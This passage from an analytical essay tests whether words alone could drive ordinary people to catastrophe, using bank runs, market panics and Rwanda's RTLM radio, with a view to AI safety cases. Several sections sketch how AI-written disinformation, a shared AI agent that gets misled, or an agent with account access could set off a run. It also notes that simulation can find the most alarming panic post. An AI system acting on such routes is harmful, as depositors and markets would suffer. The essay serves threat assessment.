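The economist Anthony Cookson and several colleagues studied Twitter's role in the crisis. Banks that Twitter users had discussed heavily before the crisis lost more of their stock market value during it, even after allowing for their bond losses and uninsured deposits. The effect was larger at banks with those weaknesses. Hour by hour, bursts of tweets about a bank came before falls in its share price, especially when the tweets came from people in the startup world, who were likely to be depositors. This suggests Twitter amplified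 a run that had real causes, but it doesn't show that tweets could have started one at a healthy bank. Share prices are also only an indirect measure of what depositors did.

Correia and colleagues point out that the banks that failed that March had all suffered large losses that pushed them toward insolvency, so this is a poor example of a rumour destroying a sound bank. It is also a poor counterexample to premise 3 of the special-means claim, because the ten largest accounts held about $13 billion and most of the rest belonged to companies and wealthy individuals rather than small savers.

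The cost passes some of the thresholds for catastrophe. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits, first estimated the cost to its fund at about $20 billion, twice Karnofsky's lower figure. Much of that came from bond losses the bank had suffered before the run, so the run caused only part of the cost.

### The panics of 1930–33

Evidence that withdrawals can do catastrophic harm has to come from many banks at once. About 9,000 American banks failed in the Great Depression. In *A Monetary History of the United States*, Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued that runs had brought down many solvent banks and made the slump much worse. Friedman's favorite example was the Bank of United States in New York, which failed in December 1930. He called it a "perfectly good bank", but later historians found that it had grown recklessly, lent heavily on real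 estate in a falling market and hidden its condition through fraud.

Even so, Correia and colleagues treat the Depression as a partial exception to their own conclusion. At its height, more banks failed than one would have predicted from the banks' earlier accounts. Depositors withdrew more from failing banks than in other periods, and shortage of cash has a bigger role than usual in the Federal Reserve's records. But in these years too, examiners judged the failed banks' loans to be very poor.

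A natural experiment in Mississippi helps to separate the effects of panic from those of bad loans. The border between two Federal Reserve districts ran through the state. The Atlanta Fed's policy was to lend generously to banks in a panic, and the St. Louis Fed's was not. As Correia and colleagues recount, the economists Gary Richardson and William Troost found that significantly fewer banks suspended business on the Atlanta side, above all in the panic of 1930. Lending also held up better there, and the economy recovered faster. Bad loans can't easily explain the difference, because cash from a central bank does not make a bad loan good. Some of the damage on the St. Louis side must have come from the panic itself.

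Bank failures hurt people who never had a deposit. A bank's staff know which local farmers and shopkeepers repay their debts, and much of this knowledge is lost when the bank closes. In the newspaper data of Correia and colleagues, lending by a city's national banks fell by about 40 per cent after a run that ended in failure. Manufacturing in large cities fell by about 5 per cent in the year after runs on weak banks. There was no such decline after runs on strong banks, and after runs that began with false information, the deposits moved to other banks in town. Correia and colleagues caution that an economic shock could have caused both the runs and the decline.

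In today's money, the Depression's losses exceed every dollar threshold that safety researchers have proposed for a catastrophe, so even a modest share of them would qualify. The panics of 1930–33 are therefore the best evidence in banking against premise 3, but they are not decisive. The economy was already collapsing, so the banks were weak and depositors' fears were reasonable. A 1938 study that Correia and colleagues cite also found that most of the money that left failing banks belonged to large depositors. Small savers took part in the panics, but nobody has shown that they would have been enough without the large depositors.

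### Three buffers and their limits

Governments and banks have three main defenses against runs, and each can be tried out on the bank with 100 depositors.

The oldest defence against a run is to stop paying. If the bank announces that it will serve only the first 25 people who come, everyone who waits is certain of $1.81, however many others panic. Nobody without a real need for cash has a reason to come early, so the bank may never have to turn anyone away. This works as long as exactly 25 people need their money. If the number varies from year to year, Diamond notes, the bank will sometimes refuse people who have bills to pay. Depositors can also be slow to return. In the data of Correia and colleagues, banks that closed and reopened lost deposits worth about 15 per cent of their assets, and these had not returned several years later. Banks that stayed open during a run lost about 5 per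 cent, and only temporarily, though their runs were probably milder to begin with.

A central bank can instead lend the bank the cash it needs, with the bank's own loans as security, so that the bank doesn't have to sell anything in a hurry. The classic rule, from the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot, is to lend freely to solvent banks, at a high interest rate and against good security. In a crisis it is often hard to tell which banks are solvent. A loan cannot rescue a bank that has already lost more than its owners put in, and help can also come too late. Silicon Valley Bank could not pledge enough of its assets to the Federal Reserve on the day of the run.

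Deposit insurance removes the reason to run. If the government guarantees the $1.28 and the $1.81, a patient depositor can ignore what the others do. Diamond explains that the government can make this promise without setting money aside, because it can tax and because it will rarely have to pay out on a large scale if people believe the promise. American experience supports him. Before federal insurance, failing banks lost an average of 13 per cent of their deposits just before they failed, according to Correia and colleagues. Since then they have lost about 2 per cent.

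Insured depositors can't lose their money, so they stop caring where they put it. When Denmark insured all deposits without limit during the 2008 financial crisis, Correia and colleagues report, money flowed disproportionately to weaker banks with riskier loans. Insurance can thus leave more weak banks in place when a later run starts. Most countries also cap the insurance, and the share of American deposits above the cap has risen considerably in recent years.

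The insurance ceiling matters a great deal for premise 3 because a typical household's savings are well below it. The people whose withdrawals are most clearly ordinary acts therefore have the least to gain from a run, and those with good reason to run are companies and the rich. But people don't always behave as they do in the model. Savers in Bulgaria and London lined up even though they had insurance. Insurance did not cover the contents of Metro Bank's safe-deposit boxes. In Bulgaria, customers of Corporate Commercial Bank had to wait from June until December for their insured money, too long for a family that needs it to buy food next week.

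## Could AI-written messages or AI agents set off a bank run?

The run on the Bank of Saga began with one woman's email. AI makes it easy to write thousands of such messages, each worded for a different reader, and to pick out the banks whose published accounts look weakest. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system for the G20 countries, warned that hostile actors could use generative AI to spread false stories and cause bank runs. Cyprus Mail's *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs UK study shows* (2025) quotes that warning while reporting on a study that tried to quantify the danger.

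A newer worry is that customers will let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, manage their savings. A run could then happen without anyone having to persuade the customers that day.

### A poll of 500 people

The number came from Say No to Disinfo, a British company that researches disinformation, and Fenimore Harper, a communications firm. The two firms were worried about fake news stories claiming that customers' money was unsafe and memes that seemed to joke about a bank's security. In February 2025 they published a poll of 500 UK residents. After seeing samples of AI-made content, 33.6 per cent of the respondents said they were "extremely likely" to move their money and another 27.2 per cent "somewhat likely", according to Tech Monitor.

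The study also estimated that £10 of social media adverts could move as much as £1 million in deposits. The firms based this on the average deposit of a UK customer, the price of adverts and estimates of how many people would see them. Tech Monitor gives a related projection that 1,000 adverts would prompt at least 405 people to move their money, two thirds of the 608 people in every thousand who called themselves likely to do so. If those 1,000 adverts cost £10, a total of £1 million would mean about £2,500 from each of the 405 people.

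The figure of 405 is the weak point, because hardly any advert gets 40 per cent of the people who see it to do anything. The respondents studied the material because a pollster asked them to, whereas most people scroll past an advert on their phone. They could also answer "extremely likely" with one click, without having to open a banking app, find another account for the money, or ignore a text from the bank denying the story.

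A bank's survival depends on the share of its deposits that is withdrawn, so the cost of moving £1 million is not very informative. Imagine a bank with a million customers who have equal deposits. At £10 per thousand, showing them all the advert costs £10,000, however many respond. If 40.5 per cent respond, the bank loses 40.5 per cent of its deposits, far more than the quarter that Silicon Valley Bank lost on the day of its run. If 1 per cent respond, it loses 1 per cent, and the amplification would have to be about 25 for the loss to reach a quarter. The poll shows that money is unlikely to be the obstacle, but it doesn't measure how many people would actually respond or how many others would follow them.

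The 33.6 per cent may include people who would have given the same answer after a story written by a human, or without any story, so it doesn't measure how many more people would act because of an AI-written one. Say No to Disinfo's line of work is a reason to check its arithmetic, but it doesn't make the poll wrong. Woody Malouf, who runs the financial crime team at the London fintech company Revolut, told Reuters he thought a bank run of this kind was unlikely but possible. The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025), an entry in its database of AI incidents and hazards, notes that news coverage of the study described no run caused by an AI system.

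### Real and simulated depositors

After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, the economist Damiano Sandri and three colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, which the Bank for International Settlements published in 2023 as *Keep Calm and Bank On*. They gave randomly chosen respondents news about bank failures and compared their answers with those of other respondents, to separate the effect of the news from what people would have said anyway. The news made people more likely to say they would withdraw deposits, and reassuring information from the authorities made them less likely to.

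So bad news changes what depositors intend to do, and official replies can undo some of the change. But the experiment used true news about a bank that had failed. An invented story about a bank that is still open may have less effect, unless something true has already made people nervous, as in Latvia, Bulgaria and London. The experiment, like the poll, also recorded intentions rather than actual withdrawals.

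Kazinnik (2024), in *Bank Run, Interrupted*, asked a language model similar questions and had it answer as a series of imaginary depositors with different demographic characteristics. The pattern of withdrawals across these groups agreed with existing studies of real people.

A later version of *Bank Run, Interrupted*, published in *Management Science*, uses a population of artificial depositors that resembles the real one. Kazinnik shows them a viral post that spreads panic and randomly varies what they hear next. She checks their answers against those of humans, then generates many more versions of the messages that vary in tone, strength or content. Finally, she puts the estimated chances of withdrawal into a contagion model, in which withdrawals spread between nearby depositors in a network.

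The online appendix to *Bank Run, Interrupted* describes the questionnaire. Respondents first gave their income and education and read about a bank run that involved a viral tweet. Each then saw one of eight versions of what happened next, which included an email or a text message from the bank, a message from the president and a message from the Federal Reserve. Finally, they had to answer yes or no to withdrawing their money and explain why.

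This method lets researchers test a thousand versions of a panic post without sending them to a real bank's customers, which would be unethical. It also lets a bank compare replying by email with replying by text before a run happens. But a persuader could use the same method to find the most alarming post.

The simulation can't show how many people would really withdraw their money. Kazinnik checks it against human answers to a hypothetical question, so even a language model that matched those answers perfectly would only predict what people say they would do. The model's training text probably also includes many accounts of Silicon Valley Bank, and the model might reproduce the way journalists describe depositors. The amplification depends on the network the researcher chose. The run will spread differently if the real network has more links, or if depositors learn about withdrawals from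 national television rather than from people near them. The ranking of the bank's possible replies is probably more reliable than any forecast of the size of the run.

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) also uses language models as depositors, but it models the bank in more detail. Its banks pay withdrawals from cash first, then sell assets at a discount, and they can process only a limited number of withdrawals at a time. This limit, which the Diamond–Dybvig model lacks, gives officials time to respond, as slow lines at the counter used to do.

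### Agents that move the money themselves

All of this assumes that a person reads the message and decides whether to move their money. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) describes tools that would move deposits between banks automatically. The customer could set rules about the interest rate, how safe a bank seems, or how widely to spread the savings. Identity checks might not stop such a tool from opening new accounts, because the customer could upload the documents once and leave the rest to the software. The paper describes the effects as uncertain but raises the possibility that runs could become significantly more frequent.

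By the autumn of 2026 the discussion had moved to actual products, especially Muse, an AI agent from Meta. *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?*, a note from the asset manager Apollo, predicted that Muse and similar assistants could soon move household cash into accounts paying 3.3 to 5.0 per cent, compared with a national average of 0.1 per cent for checking accounts. On $10,000, that means at least $330 a year instead of $10. Customers have long accepted losing this interest. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026).

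Apollo calls the sweep a bank run, but unlike in the runs of the previous section, nobody is afraid. Deposit insurance doesn't prevent it, because insured money earns no more than uninsured money in the same account. A bank can keep its customers by paying them more, which reduces its profits but doesn't force it to close. The main danger is to banks that can't afford to pay more, such as one that bought many long-term bonds when interest rates were low. Such a bank may be solvent only as long as its customers don't bother to move their money. Even then, customers would presumably sign up for agents over months or years, which gives the bank time to raise capital or find a buyer.

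Agents could set off a run if they also reacted to signs of trouble. In the bank with 100 depositors, 25 need their money early in any case. Suppose that 40 of the other 75 use the same agent and have told it to leave any bank that looks unsafe. If a false story gets past the agent's checks, the agent makes 40 withdrawals at once and the total rises to 65. Anyone who waits can then expect only $0.96, compared with $1.28 for withdrawing now, so the remaining 35 have good reason to withdraw as soon as they learn of it. If only 20 depositors used the agent, the total would be 45, waiting would still pay $1.54, and the others could stay.

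Without agents, someone who wanted to start this run would have to convince all the patient depositors that about 32 of them would panic. If 40 depositors use the same agent, he only has to mislead that one program. Common knowledge isn't needed either, because the program can follow its instruction without predicting what other people will do.

The example depends on many customers having the same agent or agents that react alike. An essay in Fintech Takes argues that agents could cause a run even if each decides separately for its own customer, and that reliance on a few underlying AI models would make this worse. Morris and Shin's model suggests a reason. Human depositors each have a slightly mistaken view of the bank, and many of their mistakes cancel out. Agents that use the same AI model and news feed would tend to make the same mistake at the same time.

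The type of software matters too. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated financial decisions with two kinds of AI. Programs using Q-learning, which learn by trial and error how much reward each action tends to bring, coordinated very well but were prone to extreme behavior resembling a bank run. Language models were less prone to it, though their behavior varied and was hard to predict. Consumer assistants are mostly built on language models, so the result is mildly reassuring about them. But it comes from a simulation, and a customer's fixed rule ("leave if the share price falls by 20 per cent") could override any caution the model has.

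AI agents could also make a run faster. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* points out that a human depositor may pause, call the bank or wait for confirmation, while an automated tool may simply carry out its instructions. But a developer could program an agent to check whether the deposit is insured before it reacts to a rumour, and in that respect it might do better than the savers who lined up in Bulgaria and London.

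### How likely are such runs?

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in a speech in Milan on November 16, 2026, that AI agents could speed up withdrawals from banks already under stress (Barr 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*). Customers once had to make the transfers themselves. *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (Charles 2026) quotes Barr as saying that agents could instead react at once to "yield differentials or stability signals" and contribute to "runs that unfold in minutes". Neither the bank's own cash management nor the regulators could keep up at that speed.

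The speed of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse makes it believable that AI could set off a bank run. Barr's evidence about agents is more modest. Major banks have already reported agents trying to act in retail accounts when the bank couldn't verify that the customer had agreed. Those incidents raise problems of fraud and consent, but they were not runs.

Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) also reports that 87 per cent of the people the Federal Reserve surveyed for its latest stability report named AI as a salient risk. The worries that Reuters lists from the survey are cyberattacks, the complicated financing of AI companies, and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint. Runs are not on that list, so the figure does little to support Barr's warning about them.

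Others consider agent-driven runs unlikely. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) gives two obstacles to Muse or another agent emptying consumers' accounts any time soon: technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. Bank executives, who have an incentive to tell investors that deposits will stay, have been more dismissive. CeFPro's *Bank executives push back against AI deposit flight fears* describes their response to a warning from the consulting firm McKinsey that agents might constantly move customers' money in search of better rates. Bill Demchak, the chief executive of PNC Financial Services, was among the most outspoken critics of that view.

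For now, AI agents face a technical obstacle to moving deposits, and banks are adding to it. *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported in October that American banks were restricting agents because of concerns about unauthorized transactions, security and liability. Preventing runs wasn't among those reasons, but an agent can't join a run if it can't move money. The restrictions may not last, because customers may want the extra interest agents could earn them, and banks may struggle to tell an agent from a customer when it uses the customer's login.

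The argument from inertia is weaker than it looks. Inertia slows the adoption of agents, because a customer who never compares interest rates may never install one. But once he has installed an agent and given it permission, it will keep moving his money unless he makes the effort to stop it. Agents could also bring down a bank without emptying all consumers' accounts. Barr and the experts could both be right, because Barr was talking about how fast a troubled bank could fail, and the experts were talking about whether agents will soon drain the whole banking system.

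### Who acts when software withdraws the money?

Premise 3 of the special-means claim is about what persuaded people can do. If AI agents withdraw money because of a false story, the run isn't a counterexample to that premise, because no person needs to have been persuaded. But the run is still harm done with words, so a developer who tested a system for hacking and for persuading humans, but not for misleading other companies' AI agents, would leave a gap in the inability argument.

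A closer counterexample is a campaign that persuades people to install an AI agent and let it move their money whenever a bank looks weak. Giving that permission is an ordinary act and harmless at the time. The persuader can win people over slowly, one by one and in private, which is a poor way to start an ordinary run. The withdrawals still come all at once, months later, when the agents react to the same signal. Until then, a bank watching for sudden changes in its customers' mood would see nothing unusual.

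The argument changes again if the agent is the AI system whose safety is in question. A system with permission to move the savings of ten million households has privileged access to their accounts. It doesn't need to persuade anyone to move their money, so its developer can't base a safety case on the claim that it lacks the means to start a run.

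## Can a wave of panic selling do lasting damage?

Selling a share is as easy as withdrawing a deposit, and a market panic involves far larger sums. On April 7, 2025, a false report about tariffs moved the value of American shares by about $2.4 trillion in ten minutes. That is more than any dollar threshold that safety researchers have proposed for a catastrophe, but a change in share prices, like a bank withdrawal, is not damage in itself.

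If a company's shares fall from $100 to $80 because of a false story, the company still has the same factories, staff and customers. An owner who sells at $80 loses $20 a share when the price recovers, and the buyer gains it.

A market panic also gives other people different incentives than a bank run does. Depositors have reason to join a run, but when shareholders sell because of a false story, the shares become cheap, and anyone with cash who knows the story is false can profit by buying. This buying limits the fall in price, unless the potential buyers can't tell whether the story is true or have no cash left.

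### From falling prices to lost jobs

Panic selling can force investors who have borrowed to sell too. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares, bought with $20 million of its own money and $80 million from a bank. The bank requires the fund's own money to make up at least a fifth of the shares' value. If prices fall by 10 per cent, the shares are worth $90 million. The fund still owes $80 million, so it has only $10 million of its own, enough to hold $50 million of shares. It has to sell the other $40 million, even if it knows the story is false. If these forced sales push prices down another 5 per cent, it has to sell $10 million more.

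If prices fall by more than 20 per cent before the fund can sell, the shares no longer cover the loan and the bank starts to lose money. A bank that must have $1 of its own for every $10 it lends may respond to a $1 billion loss by cutting its lending by $10 billion. Companies that relied on those loans to pay suppliers and wages then lay off workers who may never have owned a share.

A long enough fall in share prices can do harm even if no lender fails, because shareholders who feel poorer spend less and companies invest less. Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, reports an estimate by the Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei that a 10 per cent fall lasting through the second quarter of 2026 would take about 0.5 percentage points off American economic growth. In an economy of some $30 trillion, that is roughly $150 billion of output, more than Karnofsky's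 higher figure of $100 billion. A false message could therefore do catastrophic damage by that standard if it kept prices down for months.

### Three messages that moved markets

At 1:07 p.m. on April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 0.93 per cent, a loss that International Business Times put at $136.5 billion. Four minutes after the tweet, an analytics firm warned that it was probably a hoax, but prices were already recovering by then, Carrier Management (2013) reported. Most indexes ended the day higher, according to KQED (2013).

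Four minutes is hardly enough time for an ordinary investor to see a tweet, believe it and sell. Many analysts blamed high-frequency traders, whose programs read social media and trade within fractions of a second, though the University at Buffalo (2015) notes that nobody knows the cause for certain. The hackers also had more than ordinary means, because they had gained access to a trusted news agency's account.

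The false report of April 2025 didn't require hacking. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, had told Fox News only that the president would decide whether to pause his new tariffs. Nearly two hours later, several accounts on X posted identical messages saying Trump was considering a pause for every country except China, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets*. An account with more than 850,000 followers repeated the claim, and then CNBC and Reuters did too. Stock prices jumped, then fell back when the White House denied the story. NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025) puts the swing at $2.4 trillion in the ten minutes after 10:08 a.m.

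This was a wave of hopeful buying that reversed, so it is only indirect evidence about panic. Investors were also already frightened. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) notes that most stocks were already down 2 to 4 per cent that morning. Market Index's *How a false X post triggered a brief trillion dollar rally* (2025) attributes the move mostly to funds and other institutions, which were trading when there were few orders in the market to absorb theirs. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* attributes it to high-frequency trading, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Neither article describes ordinary investors as a main cause.

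In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay written as a fictional dispatch from June 2028, in which AI has replaced many office workers, unemployment has passed 10 per cent and shares have fallen by 38 per cent. The next day, February 23, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies dropped by about 800 points, according to Fintool's *A Viral Substack Post Is Tanking the Stock Market* (2026), an article written by an AI agent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by self-published fiction.

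The essay was only one cause of the sell-off. Investors were also worried about new tariffs, and FXStreet's *The Citrini report* (2026) argues that expectations were already stretched and that the essay gave investors an occasion to sell. Lichtenberg noted the day after the sell-off that the S&P 500 was down less than 2 per cent over the month.

Even so, the essay resembles what a persuasive AI system might write more than the two false reports do. An official can deny an explosion within minutes, but critics can only argue against a scenario set in 2028, not disprove it. The trading firm Citadel Securities argued against the essay that week, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Ordinary investors may have contributed to the selling, since individuals traded a record $5.4 trillion of shares and funds in 2025. But that total doesn't show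 who sold on February 23, and the essay had also circulated on professional trading desks.

### The crash of October 1987

All three of these market moves were small compared with the crash of October 19, 1987, when the S&P 500 fell about 20 per cent. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) traces the decline to true news from the week before, including a larger trade deficit than investors had expected and a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers.

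A few large institutions did much of the selling. In the futures market, where investors trade contracts on the future level of an index, the ten largest sellers accounted for half of the volume, excluding the firms whose job is to keep trading going. Many of the ten provided "portfolio insurance", a strategy in which a fund uses a computer model to sell more as prices fall. Portfolio insurers made about 40 per cent of the futures sales that day. One institution sold $1.1 billion of shares in thirteen blocks. To match it, 220,000 people would each have had to sell $5,000.

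Right after the crash, the economist Robert Shiller sent investors a questionnaire asking why they had sold. Carlson reports that many said they were reacting more to the fall in prices than to any particular news. Shiller concluded that mass panic had done more than the computers to cause the crash, according to Business Insider's *Most people got the cause of Black Monday's stock market crash wrong*. His survey is compatible with the trading records, because professionals can panic too. But we can't tell from a survey of motives whether small investors would have crashed the market without the big funds.

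Shortly after 1 p.m., news broke that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, had mentioned a possible temporary halt in trading. Traders feared that a closure would trap them in their positions, so they sold more.

The crash could have spread to lenders. Investors in futures have to put up cash when their positions lose value, and these *margin calls* reached about ten times their usual size. Brokers had to borrow the money before the market opened on Tuesday, and the amounts exceeded their banks' lending limits. The Federal Reserve announced that it was ready to supply cash, and its officials phoned the large New York banks to urge them to keep lending. Citicorp alone lent securities firms $1.4 billion on Tuesday, up from its usual $200 million to $400 million. The brokers made their payments. *The Federal Reserve’s Response to the 1987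 Market Crash* reports that no significant bank runs or recession occurred.

### Why 2008 was worse

In the crisis of 2008, the S&P 500 never fell by much more than 9 per cent in a day, less than half the fall of October 19, 1987. But American unemployment rose from 5 per cent at the end of 2007 to 10 per cent in October 2009.

The main difference between 1987 and 2008 is who held the losses. In 1987 they fell mostly on shareholders, many of whom could afford them. In 2008 they fell on banks and investment firms that had used borrowed money to buy home loans and securities built from them. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, had about $30 of assets for every dollar of its own, so a fall of less than 4 per cent in their value was enough to make it insolvent. It also depended on short-term loans that it had to keep renewing. When its lenders refused, it failed, and lenders grew reluctant to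 renew loans to other firms that might hold similar assets. Companies with no connection to housing then struggled to borrow.

The losses were also real, because many homeowners were not going to repay their loans whatever anyone believed. Correcting a false message therefore could not have restored the prices. The lenders who pulled out first were mostly professional investors. A false message might have started the crisis sooner, but it could not have created the bad loans.

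### Do trading halts calm a panic?

After 1987, American exchanges introduced *circuit breakers*, rules that stop all share trading when prices fall too far. Under the current rules, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13 per cent fall stops it for another 15, and a 20 per cent fall ends the day's trading. The pause gives investors time to check the news and find cash. The prospect of a pause could also speed up selling, if people rush to sell before trading stops, as traders did after the SEC chairman's remark in 1987. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

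Most of the evidence comes from March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 triggered the 7 per cent trading halt four times in ten days, once within about a second of the opening. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that prices became steadier soon after each halt and concluded that the halts had worked. The group consisted of the exchanges that run the system, advised by large trading firms, so it was judging its own rules. The halts also didn't prevent further losses, and on March 16 the index closed down 12 per cent.

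*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) gives the main evidence for a magnet effect. In its model, investors sell as a halt approaches because they don't want to be stuck with shares during it. In futures trades from 2013 to 2020, prices swung more sharply and trading increased as the index neared the limit, as the model predicts. But the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive selling just before the 2020 halts.

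China's experience suggests that the size of the limit matters. In January 2016 the authorities introduced a circuit breaker with a 5 per cent limit, then abolished it after it halted trading on two of its first four days. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports Chen's view that a limit this tight backfires in a market where prices often move a lot. Individual investors do most of the trading in China, so halts may be least reliable in the markets where ordinary people's selling matters most.

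A 15-minute pause would be about the right length for false news, since the 2013 hoax was exposed in four minutes. But neither false report triggered a halt, because neither drove the index 7 per cent below the previous close.

### What central banks can buy

A central bank can break a chain of forced sales by creating money and buying what nobody else will. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and the price of its bonds fell. Pension funds that had borrowed against these bonds had to sell them to meet their lenders' demands, which pushed the price down further. The Bank of England bought about £19 billion of bonds in less than three weeks, and the spiral stopped. Regulators then made such funds keep larger buffers. The funds coped well with the market turmoil after war broke out in the Middle East, according to the Bank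 of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026).

Central banks are less able to stop a sell-off when investors have good reason to sell. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero on Sunday, March 15, 2020, and shares had one of their worst days ever that Monday. Lower rates could help firms survive the pandemic but couldn't reopen their shops.

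### AI programs that sell together

Portfolio insurance was dangerous because many funds followed similar rules. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that AI trading strategies could create the same danger by leading firms to hold similar investments and act alike under stress. A year later, the Bank told Parliament that it was testing for such herding (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said that trading agents might also collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

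So far these are warnings about what could happen. In a survey that the Bank and another British regulator published in October 2026, 80 per cent of responding financial firms used AI agents to support decisions that humans controlled, but only 2 per cent used agents with broad autonomy. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports these figures and describes Project Logos, in which the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements study AI portfolio managers in simulated markets.

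A small number of hedge funds, which invest for wealthy clients and institutions, have already borrowed heavily to make similar trades in several countries' government bonds. This borrowing could turn herding into forced sales. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says sales by such funds contributed to a recent fall in French government bond prices, though the effects on other markets were limited.

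### What a false message needs

A false message can move prices until someone corrects it, and people who trade in the meantime lose money to those on the other side. To do lasting damage, it has to force borrowers to sell before the correction, because a fund that has sold its shares at the bottom doesn't get them back afterwards. In 1987, investors had an hour to meet a margin call made during the day. A story corrected within four minutes is too brief to force such sales, but one that people believe for an afternoon might force them if prices fell far enough.

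Ordinary investors would find it hard to cause such a fall. If an AI system persuaded ten million people to each sell $5,000 of shares on the same day, they would sell $50 billion, more than twice what individuals traded on an average day in 2025. But professionals who saw no reason for the selling could buy the shares cheaply. The crowd would do lasting harm only if those professionals were short of cash or deep in debt.

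That only partly defends premise 3 of the special-means claim, because a fragile market is a circumstance, not a special means that the sellers possess. If ten million small sales tipped a market like that of 2008 into collapse, ordinary acts would have triggered a catastrophe by any of the dollar thresholds. But it would be hard to tell how much of the damage the sales caused, since a market that fragile might soon have collapsed on true news anyway.

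## Can words alone turn crowds to killing?

Bank runs and market panics mostly destroy money, but most definitions of a catastrophe also count deaths. Measured by deaths, Rwanda is the hardest case for the special-means claim. Between April and July 1994, members of the Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 people from the Tutsi minority, which made up about a tenth of the population. That is far more than the tens of thousands of deaths that Buhl and colleagues set as the threshold in their general description of catastrophic harm.

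Most of the people whom Rwandan courts later prosecuted for the violence were civilians who belonged to no armed group. They used mainly machetes and clubs. A machete is a common farm tool and takes no training, so almost any adult was physically able to do what they did. A popular radio station had been urging them on. If the broadcasts caused the killing, then words and ordinary people were enough to cause a catastrophe.

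### The radio station and the hills

Hutu hardliners close to the government founded the station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), in 1993. It drew a large audience with pop music, gossip and call-in shows. On April 6, 1994, someone shot down the president's plane, and within days extremists took over the government. RTLM then called openly for the killing of Tutsi.

The effect of the broadcasts is hard to measure because the founders may have put their transmitters where people were already hostile. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, addressed this problem by using Rwanda's hills. Two villages in the same district can be equally high and equally far from a transmitter, yet only one gets a signal because a hill blocks it from reaching the other. He calculated the reception in 1,065 villages and compared it with the number of people later prosecuted in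 each. Nobody chose which villages lay behind a hill, so the comparison is close to an experiment.

Full RTLM reception raised the number of people prosecuted in a village by 62 to 69 per cent, compared with no reception. Most villages had only partial reception or none, and Yanagizawa-Drott attributes 9.9 per cent of participation nationwide, or about 51,000 people, to RTLM. He found no effect when he made the same comparison for Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme state broadcaster. So the effect probably came from what RTLM broadcast rather than from radio itself.

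Militia members reacted more strongly to RTLM than other people did. The station accounts for 29 per cent of the roughly 77,000 people prosecuted for organized violence, most of them militia members, but only 6.5 per cent of the 433,000 prosecuted for violence as individuals. Its effect on militias also spread between villages. About 6,000 people joined in militia violence because their own village had reception, and another 16,000 because nearby villages did, so the amplification (the total effect divided by the direct effect) was nearly four. Yanagizawa-Drott found no such spread among ordinary civilians, which would make their amplification about 1, though he can't tell from his data how far people influenced others within their own village.

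Nobody has reliable figures for deaths in each village. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths, but Yanagizawa-Drott calls that assumption speculative. Even a tenth of that number would pass the 1,000-death threshold that Buhl and colleagues use in their sketch of a safety case.

RTLM's listeners knew that it spoke for the new government, an advantage that an anonymous persuader would lack. It told them that nobody would punish them for killing Tutsi or taking Tutsi property, and that Hutus who refused to take part would count as accomplices of the enemy. These messages were credible because the government could make them true, and the army and militias did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide.

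### Two objections to the estimate

In a 2007 article, the political scientist Scott Straus argued that most writers exaggerated the power of the radio. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of the article, he points out that the killing was nationwide while the signal probably was not. Most of the killing also took place in April, whereas most of the virulent broadcasts on record date from mid-May or later. But that record is thin, because only four of the 34 transcripts he examined are known to come from the first month.

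His interviews are stronger evidence. In 2002 he surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. When he asked whether the radio had led them to take part, about 85 per cent of those who answered said no, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most had joined after an official, a local notable or a group of violent men approached them in person. Prisoners have reasons to lie, but those looking for an excuse might well have blamed the radio.

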